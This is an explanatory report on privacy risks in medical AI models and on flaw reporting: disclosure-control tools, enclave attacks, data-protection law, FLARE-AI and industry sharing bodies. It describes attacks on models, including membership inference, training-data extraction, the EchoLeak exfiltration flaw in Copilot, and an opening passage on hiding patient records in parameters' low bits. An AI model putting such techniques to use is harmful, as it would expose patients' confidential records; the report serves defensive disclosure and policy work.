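A dishonest researcher could also hide records in a model. The last binary digit of each parameter barely affects a model's answers, so someone could overwrite it with other information. In a model with a billion parameters, that makes room for 125 megabytes. Foresight's training data averaged about 175 events per person, and two bytes are enough to distinguish 40,000 types of event. The model could therefore carry the event lists, without dates, of roughly 350,000 people. Tests that examine only the model's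 answers would not find these lists. Staff could destroy anything stored this way by rounding every parameter before release.

### Rules and tools for releasing a model

A British project called GRAIMATTER set out to fill this gap in 2022. Its main report, DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), arranges its advice by stage, beginning before a project starts. Members of the public helped shape the advice, according to GRAIMATTER's 2022 summary for the public, which has the same title.

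Starting early makes sense because staff can't arrange some tests afterwards. To measure membership inference, for example, they need records of similar patients whom the researchers left out of the training data, and no such group exists if the researchers used everyone. Researchers who start late may also find that their type of model can never safely leave the secure environment, and lose months of work.

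*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes SACRO-ML, a set of free tools for these tests. One part works before and during training, extending common types of model to check whether the chosen settings are risky, for example whether they let a decision tree have branches with very few patients. The other part attacks the finished model, using methods such as membership inference and attribute inference, and reports how well the attacks work.

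Running every attack on every model takes a lot of computing. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) proposes checks that need less computing for models built from decision trees. Staff would first check the training settings, then the structure of the finished trees, and run the computationally intensive attacks only on models that pass both checks. These two checks can show that a model is risky but can't prove that it is safe.

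The same paper cites a study of British environments that found a shortage of knowledge and tools for checking machine learning. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* also calls such checking "very much a specialist activity". Work on the rules continues. The University of Dundee lists two presentations from autumn 2025 on RELEASE-AI, a framework for managing these risks.

These methods would be hard to scale to Foresight. The strongest membership attacks need many reference models, and nobody is likely to retrain Foresight hundreds of times to find out which of 57 million people it exposes. Staff could test a sample of patients with an attack that needs less computation, or add random markers to the records and retrain the model once. Either test would provide some evidence, though a modest sample could easily miss the few people at greatest risk.

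### Three ways to let people use a model

A health service that has trained a useful model can keep it inside, let outsiders send it questions, or give them the file.

| Way of use | Who can attack | What they can try | What theft of the file adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stays inside | Approved researchers; anyone who steals a login | All the attacks, but under supervision and beside the records themselves | Unlimited private testing, although a thief who got this far might take the records too |
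| Outsiders query it | Every user of the service | Membership and attribute inference; extraction of training data; building a copy | The parameters, exact probabilities, and an end to limits and logs |
| File is released | Anyone who has a copy | All of these, with full view of the parameters and no supervision | Nothing if the file is public; if only partners have it, a holder who has signed no contract |

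An approved researcher gains little by attacking a model that stays inside the secure environment, because they can already see the de-identified records. The larger risk comes from what they export. An artificial patient history generated by Foresight might closely follow a real one, so staff should treat it like an individual record. An average over thousands of predictions is much safer to export.

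The operator of a query service can limit the number of queries and look for suspicious patterns. Limits help against someone trying to extract training data or copy the model, which usually takes many queries. But they do little against an attacker who wants to know whether a particular person was in the training data, because that may take only one. Hiding the model's exact probabilities would hinder that attacker more than limiting queries.

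medConfidential argues that health services should do all the testing inside and export only what they learn, such as which patients benefit from a drug. A finding of that kind is easy to check and to challenge. But doctors can't use it in place of a model that estimates the risk for the patient in front of them from hundreds of past events. Keeping models inside also has a scientific cost, since other researchers can't repeat the work.

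If doctors are ever to use a model like Foresight, a query service run by the health service seems the best compromise. The operator could withdraw the model, replace it with a safer version or cut off a user, none of which is possible once the model file has been released. The operator would also have to protect the patient histories that doctors send with their questions.

### Hardware enclaves

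A cloud company often owns the computers on which a model runs. Encryption protects data on a disk or in transit, but a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and an administrator or an intruder with control of the machine could then copy it. A hardware enclave is a protected area that keeps its data encrypted in memory while a program runs. The processor decrypts the data only within the chip, and even the machine's operating system can't read it.

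A hospital can use remote attestation to check an enclave from a distance before sending records to the model inside it.

1. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the program loaded into the enclave.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The hospital checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.
4. If both match, the hospital sends its records, encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.

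The check gives the hospital evidence that a genuine chip is running a particular program, which is stronger assurance than a cloud company's promise not to look at the data. It can also let a model's owner run the model on a hospital's machines without letting the hospital copy the file. But the check can't show that the program is well written. An enclave also doesn't prevent leaks through the model's answers, so a user can attack a model inside one as easily as any other model they can query.

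In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves: Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. Each used a small device placed between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost from about $50 to just under $1,000, and together the attacks affected Intel and AMD enclaves. Memory encryption in these chips was designed for speed, and the same data stored in the same place always produced the same encrypted result. The attacks exploited this repetition.

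In two of the attacks, the researchers recovered the secret keys used for attestation. This is worse than reading one machine's memory, because an attacker with such a key can make an unprotected computer pass as a genuine enclave. The hospital's check will then succeed, and the attacker can read everything the hospital sends.

Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to resist someone with physical access to the hardware. Enclaves therefore remain useful against remote intruders and most of a cloud company's staff, but they are much weaker against a technician who can open the machine or a government that can order one to. A hospital that relies on an enclave still needs to know where the computer is and who can physically access it.

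### When a model counts as personal data

If a model contains personal data, data protection law applies to the model file. Its owner needs a legal basis for sharing it, and patients may have rights over it, sometimes including the right to have their data erased. If the model is anonymous, those duties end when training ends.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, because they contain only fragments of words and the mathematical relationships between them. That December, however, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that regulators must decide case by case.

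For a model to count as anonymous under the Opinion, two things must be very unlikely, given all the means that someone might reasonably use:

- that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model
- that anyone could obtain such data through queries, even by accident

The Board expects developers to support a claim of anonymity with evidence, including tests against membership inference and the reconstruction of training data. A good average result on these tests is poor evidence of anonymity if a few patients are almost certain to be identified, as in the Munich audit of diagnostic models. The Board also warns in its Opinion that unlawful training can make later use of a model unlawful, unless the developer has made the model anonymous. A dispute like the one over Foresight could therefore affect a model long after training.

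The Opinion guides regulators, but courts make the final decision. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about coded survey responses that the same data can be personal for an organisation that can identify the people in it, but not for a recipient that has no reasonable way to do so. By that reasoning, a model might be personal data for the hospital that holds the records and anonymous for a company abroad that could not reasonably identify the patients.

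Foresight falls under British law, where the Opinion has no force. The law firm Bevan Brittan (2026) reports that in a 2026 case involving the retailer DSG, the Court of Appeal judged whether stolen data was personal from the point of view of the company that held it, not the thief. The case did not involve AI, but if courts apply the same approach to models, a hospital could not excuse the loss of a model file by showing that the thief could not identify anyone.

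The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025, will make the question more pressing. It will let approved users train algorithms on health records from across the EU, but they must work in secure environments and may download only non-personal data. Patients will be able to opt out of such uses, with some exceptions. Most of these rules apply from March 2029.

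Under those rules, a model trained on patient records could presumably leave the secure environment only if it were anonymous. Neither the regulation nor the Opinion sets a numerical limit for anonymity. A regulator would have to decide whether traces as faint as those in the Imperial College audit are small enough to ignore.

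## FLARE-AI: sending one flaw report to every affected organisation

A researcher who discovers that a medical model leaks confidential data may need to tell more than the company that sold it. That company may have fine-tuned someone else's base model, and other companies may have sold other hospitals products built on the same base. Lauren McIlvenny of the Software Engineering Institute explains in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* that someone who finds a flaw in one system usually isn't checking everyone else's.

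Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. On 1 July 2026 they released FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), a free website meant to replace those forms with a single one. Much of its design comes from software security.

### How software companies handle a vulnerability

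Coordinated disclosure has developed over about 30 years, and CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, dates from 1999. A typical case goes like this.

1. The finder privately tells the supplier, or a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon.
2. The supplier reproduces the problem and works on a fix. If other suppliers have the same problem, the coordinator brings them in.
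3. An organisation with authority to issue CVE numbers, often the supplier itself, reserves one. MITRE, the non-profit that manages the catalogue, settles disputes.
4. The supplier releases the fix and publishes the CVE entry, which names the product and the type of weakness. A separate scoring system rates the severity out of 10.
5. Customers check whether they have the product and update it.

EchoLeak, a flaw in the AI office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, went through this process fairly smoothly. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker could have used it to obtain an organisation's private information without any action by the user. The security firm Aim reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 (Willison, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*).

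Microsoft reserved a CVE number on 9 April and published the entry on 11 June, with a severity score of 9.3, according to Lutra Security's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025). It fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

Even this flaw did not fit the CVE format well. A CVE entry normally lists the versions customers should replace, but this one lists no version number, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* tags Copilot as a service that runs only on the supplier's machines. Customers had nothing to install and no old version to examine. Microsoft publishes some of these entries only to disclose what happened. In *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, its advisory about another Copilot flaw, Microsoft explains that it had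 already dealt with the problem and published the entry "to provide further transparency".

Still, one company controlled the product, nobody could defend the behaviour, and Microsoft could fix it for every customer at once.

### Why a model that leaks membership is harder

If a diagnostic model lets outsiders work out who was in its training data, this arguably meets CVE's definition of a vulnerability, which covers any weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality. Problems arise when the supplier tries to fix it.

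To fix a model, a supplier may have to retrain it, change its design or redefine its purpose, as Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) explain in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*. A retrained medical model makes slightly different predictions, so each hospital would want to test it on patients' records before relying on it. That could take months, during which the old model would keep leaking.

The evidence is also statistical. People expect a spam filter to miss some emails, so a report of one missed email is of little use to its maker. Cattell and colleagues argue that a report becomes valuable when it describes an easy, repeatable way past the filter. By the same reasoning, one correct guess about a patient doesn't prove that a diagnostic model has a flaw, so the finder has to measure the attack's true and false positive rates.

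The same attack will usually work on other models. Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that nearly every model is potentially vulnerable to well-known types of attack, so a catalogue of weaknesses would mostly list what specialists already know. They would rather record which weaknesses attackers exploit in practice, and in which systems.

Proving the flaw may require patient records and the supplier's secret model, which the finder cannot share. Bieringer and colleagues suggest identifying the underlying cause and demonstrating it on a public model with unrelated data, so that other suppliers can test their own systems. This would work well for a language model that repeats its training text. It would help less with membership inference, because a supplier needs to know whether its own model exposes its own patients. The finder could instead send the test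 code for the supplier to run on its own records.

A flaw in a model can still receive a CVE entry. The security company Proofpoint received one in 2020 because attackers could use its system's answers to copy the model, and the remedy was to give out less information with each answer. A hospital could fix a leaky diagnostic model the same way. But when researchers found a way past Cylance's malware detector, CERT/CC published a warning and no CVE entry followed. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues could name only two CVE entries that concerned machine-learning systems themselves.

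Under Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, a problem in an AI system counts as a security vulnerability only if nearly everyone would agree that it is undesirable, malicious people could soon use it to do concrete harm, and a specific technical fix is feasible. EchoLeak easily meets all three conditions. A membership leak might not meet the third, but the patients would be just as exposed.

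### Earlier proposals, and a prediction of failure

Cattell and colleagues proposed a separate process for AI that would cover any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated purpose and limits. Developers would have to write down that purpose and those limits in advance, and an independent panel would settle disputes over whether something was a flaw. Hundreds of volunteers tried out a version at DEF CON, a hacking conference. The written statement may be the most useful part for a hospital, because a supplier that has stated its model does not reveal who was in the training data can't later dismiss a leak as normal behaviour.

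In 2025, 34 researchers called for a standard report form, legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, and a central office to handle reports. Longpre and Appel explain in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that this office would pass each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw. For sensitive flaws, it would also decide how long the details should stay confidential. FLARE-AI provides the form and the beginnings of a delivery system, but it has no central office.

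Bieringer and colleagues think that adapting the existing methods is "doomed to fail". Software suppliers get time to fix a flaw before it is published, but an AI supplier may still have no fix when that time runs out. Attackers can also vary their inputs endlessly, so the number of incidents could overwhelm a process in which lawyers and engineers must discuss each one. When a flaw might come from the data, the base model or the surrounding software, each team can assume that another team is responsible for fixing it.

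*Mind the Gap* proposes that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, with an independent body overseeing the process. Calling the old process "doomed" seems too strong, given how well it handled EchoLeak. FLARE-AI adapts much of that old process, and two of its contributors, Sean McGregor and Kevin Paeth, also worked on *Mind the Gap*. But the problem with waiting periods is serious for medical models, and a better reporting form doesn't solve it.

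### Five problems with existing forms

To design the website, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Some belong to developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and others to security bodies or public databases of AI incidents. The table lists the five problems they found and how they addressed each.

| Problem | What they found in the 12 systems | What FLARE-AI does |
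|---|---|---|
| Finding the right form | Many AI researchers didn't know which forms existed; only 3 systems allowed anonymous reports | Lists 15 reporting systems with advice on when to use each; makes contact details optional |
| Knowing what counts | Some accepted only vulnerabilities, others only certain incidents | Accepts every kind of flaw |
| Collecting useful details | Forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and most asked for a model's name but not its version | Requires 6 fields and offers up to 30 |
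| Passing reports on | 8 systems had arrangements for sharing, but there was little sign of developers sharing with competitors | Produces one report that several organisations can use |
| Handling illegal material | Few gave guidance on images of child sexual abuse, which can be illegal even to possess | Stops the report and directs the person to the proper authorities |

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. People who file reports wanted a short form, while those who receive them wanted plenty of detail. Some security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found.

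Their comments led to many small changes. For example, the label "policy violations" became "potential policy violations", because the original seemed to imply that the reporter had done something wrong. The form now also asks separately about harm to individuals and to society, since a flaw that harms each person only a little can do a lot of harm across millions of users.

None of the 32 organisations was a hospital or a health regulator, so the form is better suited to reporting a flaw in a well-known chatbot than one in a specialised medical product.

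### From the form to the recipients

Reporters start the form by answering three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Their answers determine which questions come next. For instance, they see questions about attackers only if misuse is plausible. They then identify the system and describe the flaw, and can add instructions for reproducing it, supporting files and an estimate of its severity.

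The website turns the answers into a JSON-LD file, in which each item has a label with a shared definition. Software can therefore find the affected model or the planned publication date without a person reading the whole report. In a sample report by Longpre and colleagues, the finder intends to publish within 30 days. Recipients said they needed this information to decide what to deal with first, but only CERT/CC and Google already asked for it.

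The site then suggests recipients based on the model and the type of flaw, and the reporter chooses among them. The design gives developers the full technical details but limits incident databases to information fit for the public. FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally, and reporters can download the file if they prefer to send it themselves.

Longpre and colleagues describe a choice of dozens of recipients. But according to Zhu and colleagues, the site delivered reports to only "a few organizations" at launch, which they did not name or count. For all the others, the site lists suggested recipients and produces a file that the reporter has to send.

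Carnegie Mellon University identifies one working FLARE-AI connection, to VINCE, CERT/CC's case-handling system. CERT/CC's experts review each report and, if it seems sound, contact the affected suppliers. They can also issue CVE numbers and public warnings. This may be the most valuable connection FLARE-AI could have, because CERT/CC can look for the same flaw in other companies' products.

But CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has moved its own cases to a new platform called VINCE-NT. Since 17 November 2026, anyone who wants CISA to act has had to report there, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*. A researcher who wants help from both CISA and the CERT Coordination Center may again have to fill in two forms.

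There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up fixes. Longpre and colleagues leave that for future research. Congress may create an official counterpart. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill introduced on 18 June 2026, would have the standards agency NIST run a voluntary reporting programme. The programme would include a national database of AI flaws, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. Members of the FLARE-AI group advised on the bill.

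### A leaky risk model in forty hospitals

Suppose a company trains a model on the records of 20,000 people treated for opioid addiction at several clinic chains. It sells copies to forty hospitals, which use the model to predict who might overdose after surgery. A researcher at one of the clinic chains gets permission to test the model. She knows which of her chain's patients were in the training data, so she can check how well a membership attack works.

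The attack flags 160 of 2,000 patients who were in the training data (a true positive rate of 8 per cent) and 10 of 10,000 similar patients who weren't (a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent). If an employer believed there was a 1 per cent chance that a worker's record was in the data, a positive result would raise that to about 45 per cent and suggest that the worker had been treated for addiction.

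On FLARE-AI's form, she says she knows of no harm so far but that someone could misuse the flaw. Her report gives the product and version, the access an attacker would need, both rates and the number of patients used to measure each. The number of patients affects how precise the rates are. With 10 false alarms among 10,000 patients from outside the training data, the true false positive rate is probably between 0.05 and 0.18 per cent. If she had tested only 200 such patients and flagged none, the true rate could have been as high as 1.5 per cent, and the company could reasonably have called her evidence weak.

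She also attaches her test code, but no patient records. Repeating the test with the model's answers reduced to "low", "medium" or "high" risk would give the report evidence on whether this temporary protection works.

The timetable below is one reasonable way to release the information.

| Who learns of the flaw | When | What they receive | What she withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company and CERT/CC | Immediately | The full report and test code | Patient records |
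| The forty hospitals and the clinics that supplied records | Within two weeks | The affected version, what it could reveal, and temporary protections | The test code |
| The public | After 90 days | A warning that this version leaks membership, and the company's response | The test code |
| Other researchers | When the hospitals have replaced the model, or after a year at the latest | The method and overall results | Patient records |

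If CERT/CC suspects that the flaw comes from a base model, it should bring in that model's developer and others who have built on it. The hospitals need to hear early because they can reduce the risk long before the company has retrained anything. The one-year limit prevents the company from keeping the method secret indefinitely by never finishing the new model. However, once the method is published, anyone who has kept an old copy of the model could use the method on it.

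FLARE-AI could help with the initial report, at least through CERT/CC. It would help much less in reaching the forty hospitals, since only the company may know who bought the model. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data as a problem for later versions of FLARE-AI to address. For now, CERT/CC would have to persuade the company to contact its customers, or publish a warning and hope the hospitals see it. Bieringer and colleagues recommend recording the exact version of every model and dataset that a product reuses. A hospital with that record could check within minutes whether a warning applied to it.

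Until a new model arrives, the hospital can show risk bands instead of exact percentages, remove access for people who don't need it, and find stray copies of the model file. Limiting the number of queries would help less. The hospital could also switch the model off, but then doctors might miss a patient who is about to overdose. If only a few anaesthetists use the model, keeping it running with risk bands seems sensible. If outside doctors can query it over the internet, the hospital should close that access immediately.

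The hospitals have little reason to hurry. Protective measures would inconvenience them, but the people at risk are the clinics' former patients, most of whom have probably never been to any of the forty hospitals. The company's contracts should therefore require customers to apply urgent protections when the company asks.

### Whether more reports would help attackers

Each additional recipient of a report makes a leak more likely. If each of a dozen organisations had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11 per cent. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaws in one place could attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally. Copies could still leak from the recipients' inboxes.

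The best reply is to send different people different information. A hospital can switch from percentages to risk bands without the attack code, so there is no reason to send it the code. Secrecy also protects less than it used to, because AI tools make it easier for someone else to find the same flaw. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan from OpenAI for handling software flaws found by AI, in which the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. The company behind a medical model shouldn't make that decision alone, because it might prefer that its customers never found out. CERT/CC is better placed to decide because it has no product to sell.

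Developers already exchange some information through closed groups such as the Frontier Model Forum. These groups may keep secrets better, but an addiction clinic is unlikely to be a member, so it would probably not receive the information they share.

### Whether bad reports would swamp the staff

AI has also made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes machine-written reports overloading security teams and obscuring a real flaw in Apple's software. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing company Humane Intelligence, told Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, that she expects FLARE-AI to be flooded with reports about minor issues. Sending one report to many organisations makes this worse, since one worthless report can waste the time of a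 dozen teams.

FLARE-AI's structured questions help staff sort reports, but a chatbot can fill in the six required fields as easily as a person can. Security researchers who tried the form also warned about near-identical reports and suggested software to recognise similar ones. Asking for evidence would probably deter more people from sending invented reports. Longpre and Appel recommend that reports about a model's output include figures on how often the problem occurs. The addiction clinic's researcher could easily supply these. Someone who had asked a chatbot to invent a flaw would have to invent the figures too, and the company could check them by running the test.

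Reports from unknown senders should probably go to one coordinator first and reach other organisations only after it has checked them. That would delay some genuine warnings by a few days. When a flaw takes months to fix, the delay is worth accepting so that busy hospital staff will take the reports seriously.

### Whether finders risk legal action

A supplier's terms of use may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and someone testing a model could easily be accused of either. Longpre and Appel want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow published rules. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) finds that none of the ten US state bills on advanced AI it examines contains a safe harbour for security research done with AI's help. The bills regulate developers, not researchers,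 but Disclose.io still expects them to discourage research.

FLARE-AI lets people report anonymously, which protects them if thousands of people could have found the flaw. Anonymity would do little for the researcher at the addiction clinics. Few people know which patients were in the training data, so the company could soon guess who had tested the model.

A promise from the company would not fully protect her either. Her attack uses patients' records, so she also needs the clinics' permission and must comply with health privacy law, and the company can't waive either requirement. She should get the clinics' permission in writing before she starts.

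Hospitals can do something about the rest when they buy a model. A hospital could refuse contract terms that stop it from examining the product closely, and insist on the right to test the model, to let outside researchers test it, and to report what they find to a coordinator. A company might refuse one hospital, but it would find it hard to refuse if forty hospitals asked for the same terms.

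## The Frontier Model Forum and industry sharing centres

A company that finds a flaw in its AI model, or discovers that someone has attacked it, can warn its competitors through a closed group. Six large AI developers do this through the Frontier Model Forum, and hospitals share warnings about cyberattacks through Health-ISAC. A hospital that trains its own model may not get the information it needs from either group.

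### Why competitors share, and why they hold back

Attackers often try the same method on one company after another, so a warning from the first victim can protect the rest. But the warning may expose a weakness the victim hasn't fixed, identify one of its customers, or reveal how it trained its model.

Suppose six companies each discover one attack a year. Sharing a warning takes 2 points from the sender, for the risk and staff time involved, and gives 1 point to each of the other five. The table shows how one company fares over the year.

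| | The other five share | The other five keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| It shares | 5 − 2 = 3 | −2 |
| It keeps quiet | 5 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, the company is 2 points better off keeping quiet. If all six reason this way, each gets 0 when it could have had 3.

A group can change this by withholding warnings from members that don't contribute. A company that doesn't share then gets 0 even if the others do. The rule works only once enough companies take part, because in this example a company needs warnings from at least three others to come out ahead. The founding members therefore have good reason to all sign up at once.

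*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda for the field, lists membership fees, expected contributions and reporting requirements tied to access as the usual remedies in other industries. Fees pay for staff, but a company can pay its fee without sharing its warnings. A contribution requirement is more direct, although a company could meet it with trivial reports.

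Anonymous submission reduces the sender's risk. A member sends its report to the group's staff, who remove its name before passing the report on. The staff still know who sent it, so they can check that everyone contributes. Anonymity works better in a large group than a small one. Among six AI developers, the other five may be able to guess from a report's technical details whose model it describes.

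Groups also limit how widely recipients may share a warning. Many use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that senders attach to warnings. Red restricts the warning to its recipients. Amber lets them tell colleagues and clients who need to know, green lets them tell others in their field, and clear lets them tell anyone. A strict label protects the sender but can make a warning useless, for example if a security chief can't tell the engineers who would fix the flaw. The labels also depend on trust, because no software stops a recipient from forwarding an email.

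### The Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit supported by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most advanced AI models. *FMF Information Sharing* sets out what the agreement covers.

| Category | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Weaknesses that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks, which are inputs that get past a model's safeguards; data poisoning |
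| Threats | Attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it | Details of a possible attacker or their methods |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Helping to develop biological weapons; carrying out cyberattacks |

A member that found 250 poisoned documents in its training data could therefore warn the others under the first category. The agreement is deliberately narrow. The Frontier Model Forum argues in its May 2026 briefing, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, that a narrow scope brings together the teams working on each problem and spares them many irrelevant reports.

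Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security, in nine permitted ways that include testing their own models and improving their safeguards. This rule is meant to stop a company from using a rival's warning to gain a commercial advantage. It is probably hard to enforce, because safety improvements can also help a company commercially. A company that uses a rival's collection of jailbreaks to make its own model safer also makes that model easier to sell.

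The Forum also wants to keep this sharing separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority. It argues that companies would tell the group less about problems if doing so could oblige them to tell a regulator too. That is probably true, but the separation also suits companies that would rather not tell a regulator, and it could mean that five competitors learn of a flaw long before anyone who represents the public.

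### What outsiders can't check

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to produce guidance and test datasets for questions about biology and cybersecurity that have both legitimate and harmful uses. The Forum's May briefing says the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

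Neither document gives figures or describes any cases. An outsider can't tell how many warnings the members exchanged, whether all six contributed, whether any warning arrived in time to stop an attack, or what the members held back. The last of these matters most if companies are tempted to receive information without sharing their own. The Forum depends on these companies for support, so it has little reason to publicise a disappointing first year.

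The Forum could publish how many warnings members shared in each category, how many members contributed, and how long they typically waited after discovering a problem before sharing it. The contents of the warnings have to stay secret, but these figures would not help an attacker.

### How Health-ISAC differs

Health-ISAC is the sharing centre for health care, and it serves hospitals, insurers, drug companies and the makers of medical devices. An alert usually moves through an ISAC like this:

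1. A hospital discovers an attack, such as an email that installs malicious software. It sends the centre the technical details, including the sender's address and a digital fingerprint of the file.
2. The centre's analysts compare the report with others and with public information, and remove the hospital's name.
3. They add advice and a label that limits who may see the alert.
4. They send it to the members, some of whom feed the technical details directly into software that blocks the attack.
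5. Other members report whether they have seen the same attack, and the analysts update the alert.

Device makers are useful members because they can fix the flaws hospitals find. A hospital that discovers a flaw in an infusion pump can reach the manufacturer through the same group that warns other hospitals.

Small hospitals mostly receive alerts rather than contribute them. A large hospital group can employ people to watch its network day and night, while a small hospital may have one technician who handles security along with everything else. Large hospitals have reason to accept this, because sending an alert to one more member takes almost no effort, and an attacker who breaks into a small hospital may be able to reach larger ones through shared suppliers or networks for exchanging records.

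Small hospitals may soon need these alerts more. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told Congress in June that AI is likely to hit small, poorly funded operators especially hard, including those in health care (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Skilled attackers used to ignore many of these operators because attacking them wasn't worth the effort, but automation reduces that effort. The alerts help only if someone at the hospital has time to act on them.

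This dependence also means that small hospitals rarely hear about problems that large ones don't look for. If no large hospital tests its models for leaks, for example, there will be no alerts about leaky models.

It is unclear whether Health-ISAC would handle such an alert anyway. Health-ISAC's *ISACs confront AI's promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing* covers how ISACs might use AI themselves, for example to send alerts faster or gather public information for daily reports. Denise Anderson, who runs Health-ISAC, also chairs the National Council of ISACs, which was considering a working group on using AI responsibly. None of this deals with flaws in hospitals' own models. A member could presumably report such a flaw, but the usual alert would need a different format, because a model that reveals who was in its training data has no malicious file for other hospitals to block.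 Those hospitals would need to know which base model and version the leaking model came from and how to test their own models.

### The AI-ISAC that the US government proposed

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) to share information about AI security threats among critical industries. The plan called for the Department of Homeland Security to set it up with the White House's cybersecurity office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of an industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication.

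Seven months later, the government was still discussing the centre. Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, told reporters in February 2026 that a memo with several options was going through government and that he knew of no timetable, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He wanted to avoid duplicating private groups and to design the centre well enough that companies wouldn't feel the need to build a rival.

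The government has since focused on other bodies. In July 2026 it launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities (K&L Gates, 2026, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*). In October, President Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, civil society groups and the operators of critical infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*).

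CISA, which had been working on the AI-ISAC, was missing from the public plans for the task force. Experts thought this could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators (Geller, *As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026). On 12 November, the task force discussed how AI developers should report safety incidents and share security information, but adopted no rule (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026, relaying a Reuters report).

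The government had apparently not launched the AI-ISAC by early December 2026, and a launch soon seems unlikely because CISA is not actively involved. A separate organisation took the same name in October 2025, as it announced in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

### Whether AI needs a centre of its own

The IT-ISAC, which serves the information technology industry, thinks a new centre is unnecessary. In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, it argues that AI is one of many tools that attackers use, and that nobody has set up separate ISACs for phishing or malware. An ISAC is useful because its analysts look at every threat to their members and decide which matter most. The IT-ISAC already has forums for AI threats, and the government could send it information today.

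Meserole similarly argued to Congress that building on existing trusted relationships would be faster. Both he and the IT-ISAC represent existing channels, so neither is neutral. But some evidence suggests that existing centres can adapt. In September 2026, the Center for Internet Security (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI and the ISAC for state and local governments to explore how AI could improve their cyber defences.

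The IT-ISAC's argument works well when attackers use AI as a tool, since a hospital blocks a malicious email the same way whether a person or a machine wrote it, but less well when the AI model is the target. Gekker and colleagues argue that existing channels were not built to collect AI-specific incidents, remove the sensitive details and pass them on among competing companies. A few AI laboratories also hold most of the knowledge, and a finding can be out of date within months. Gekker and colleagues credit the Forum with some coordination but see gaps in its membership, depth on security and day-to-day sharing.

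In August 2026, the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation called on the government to make AI a critical infrastructure sector, alongside the existing 16, with CISA in charge (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The designation would give a new sharing centre a ready-made membership. It would also give AI companies access to federal help, much of it free, including intelligence about threats. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted that government departments would fight over who should lead.

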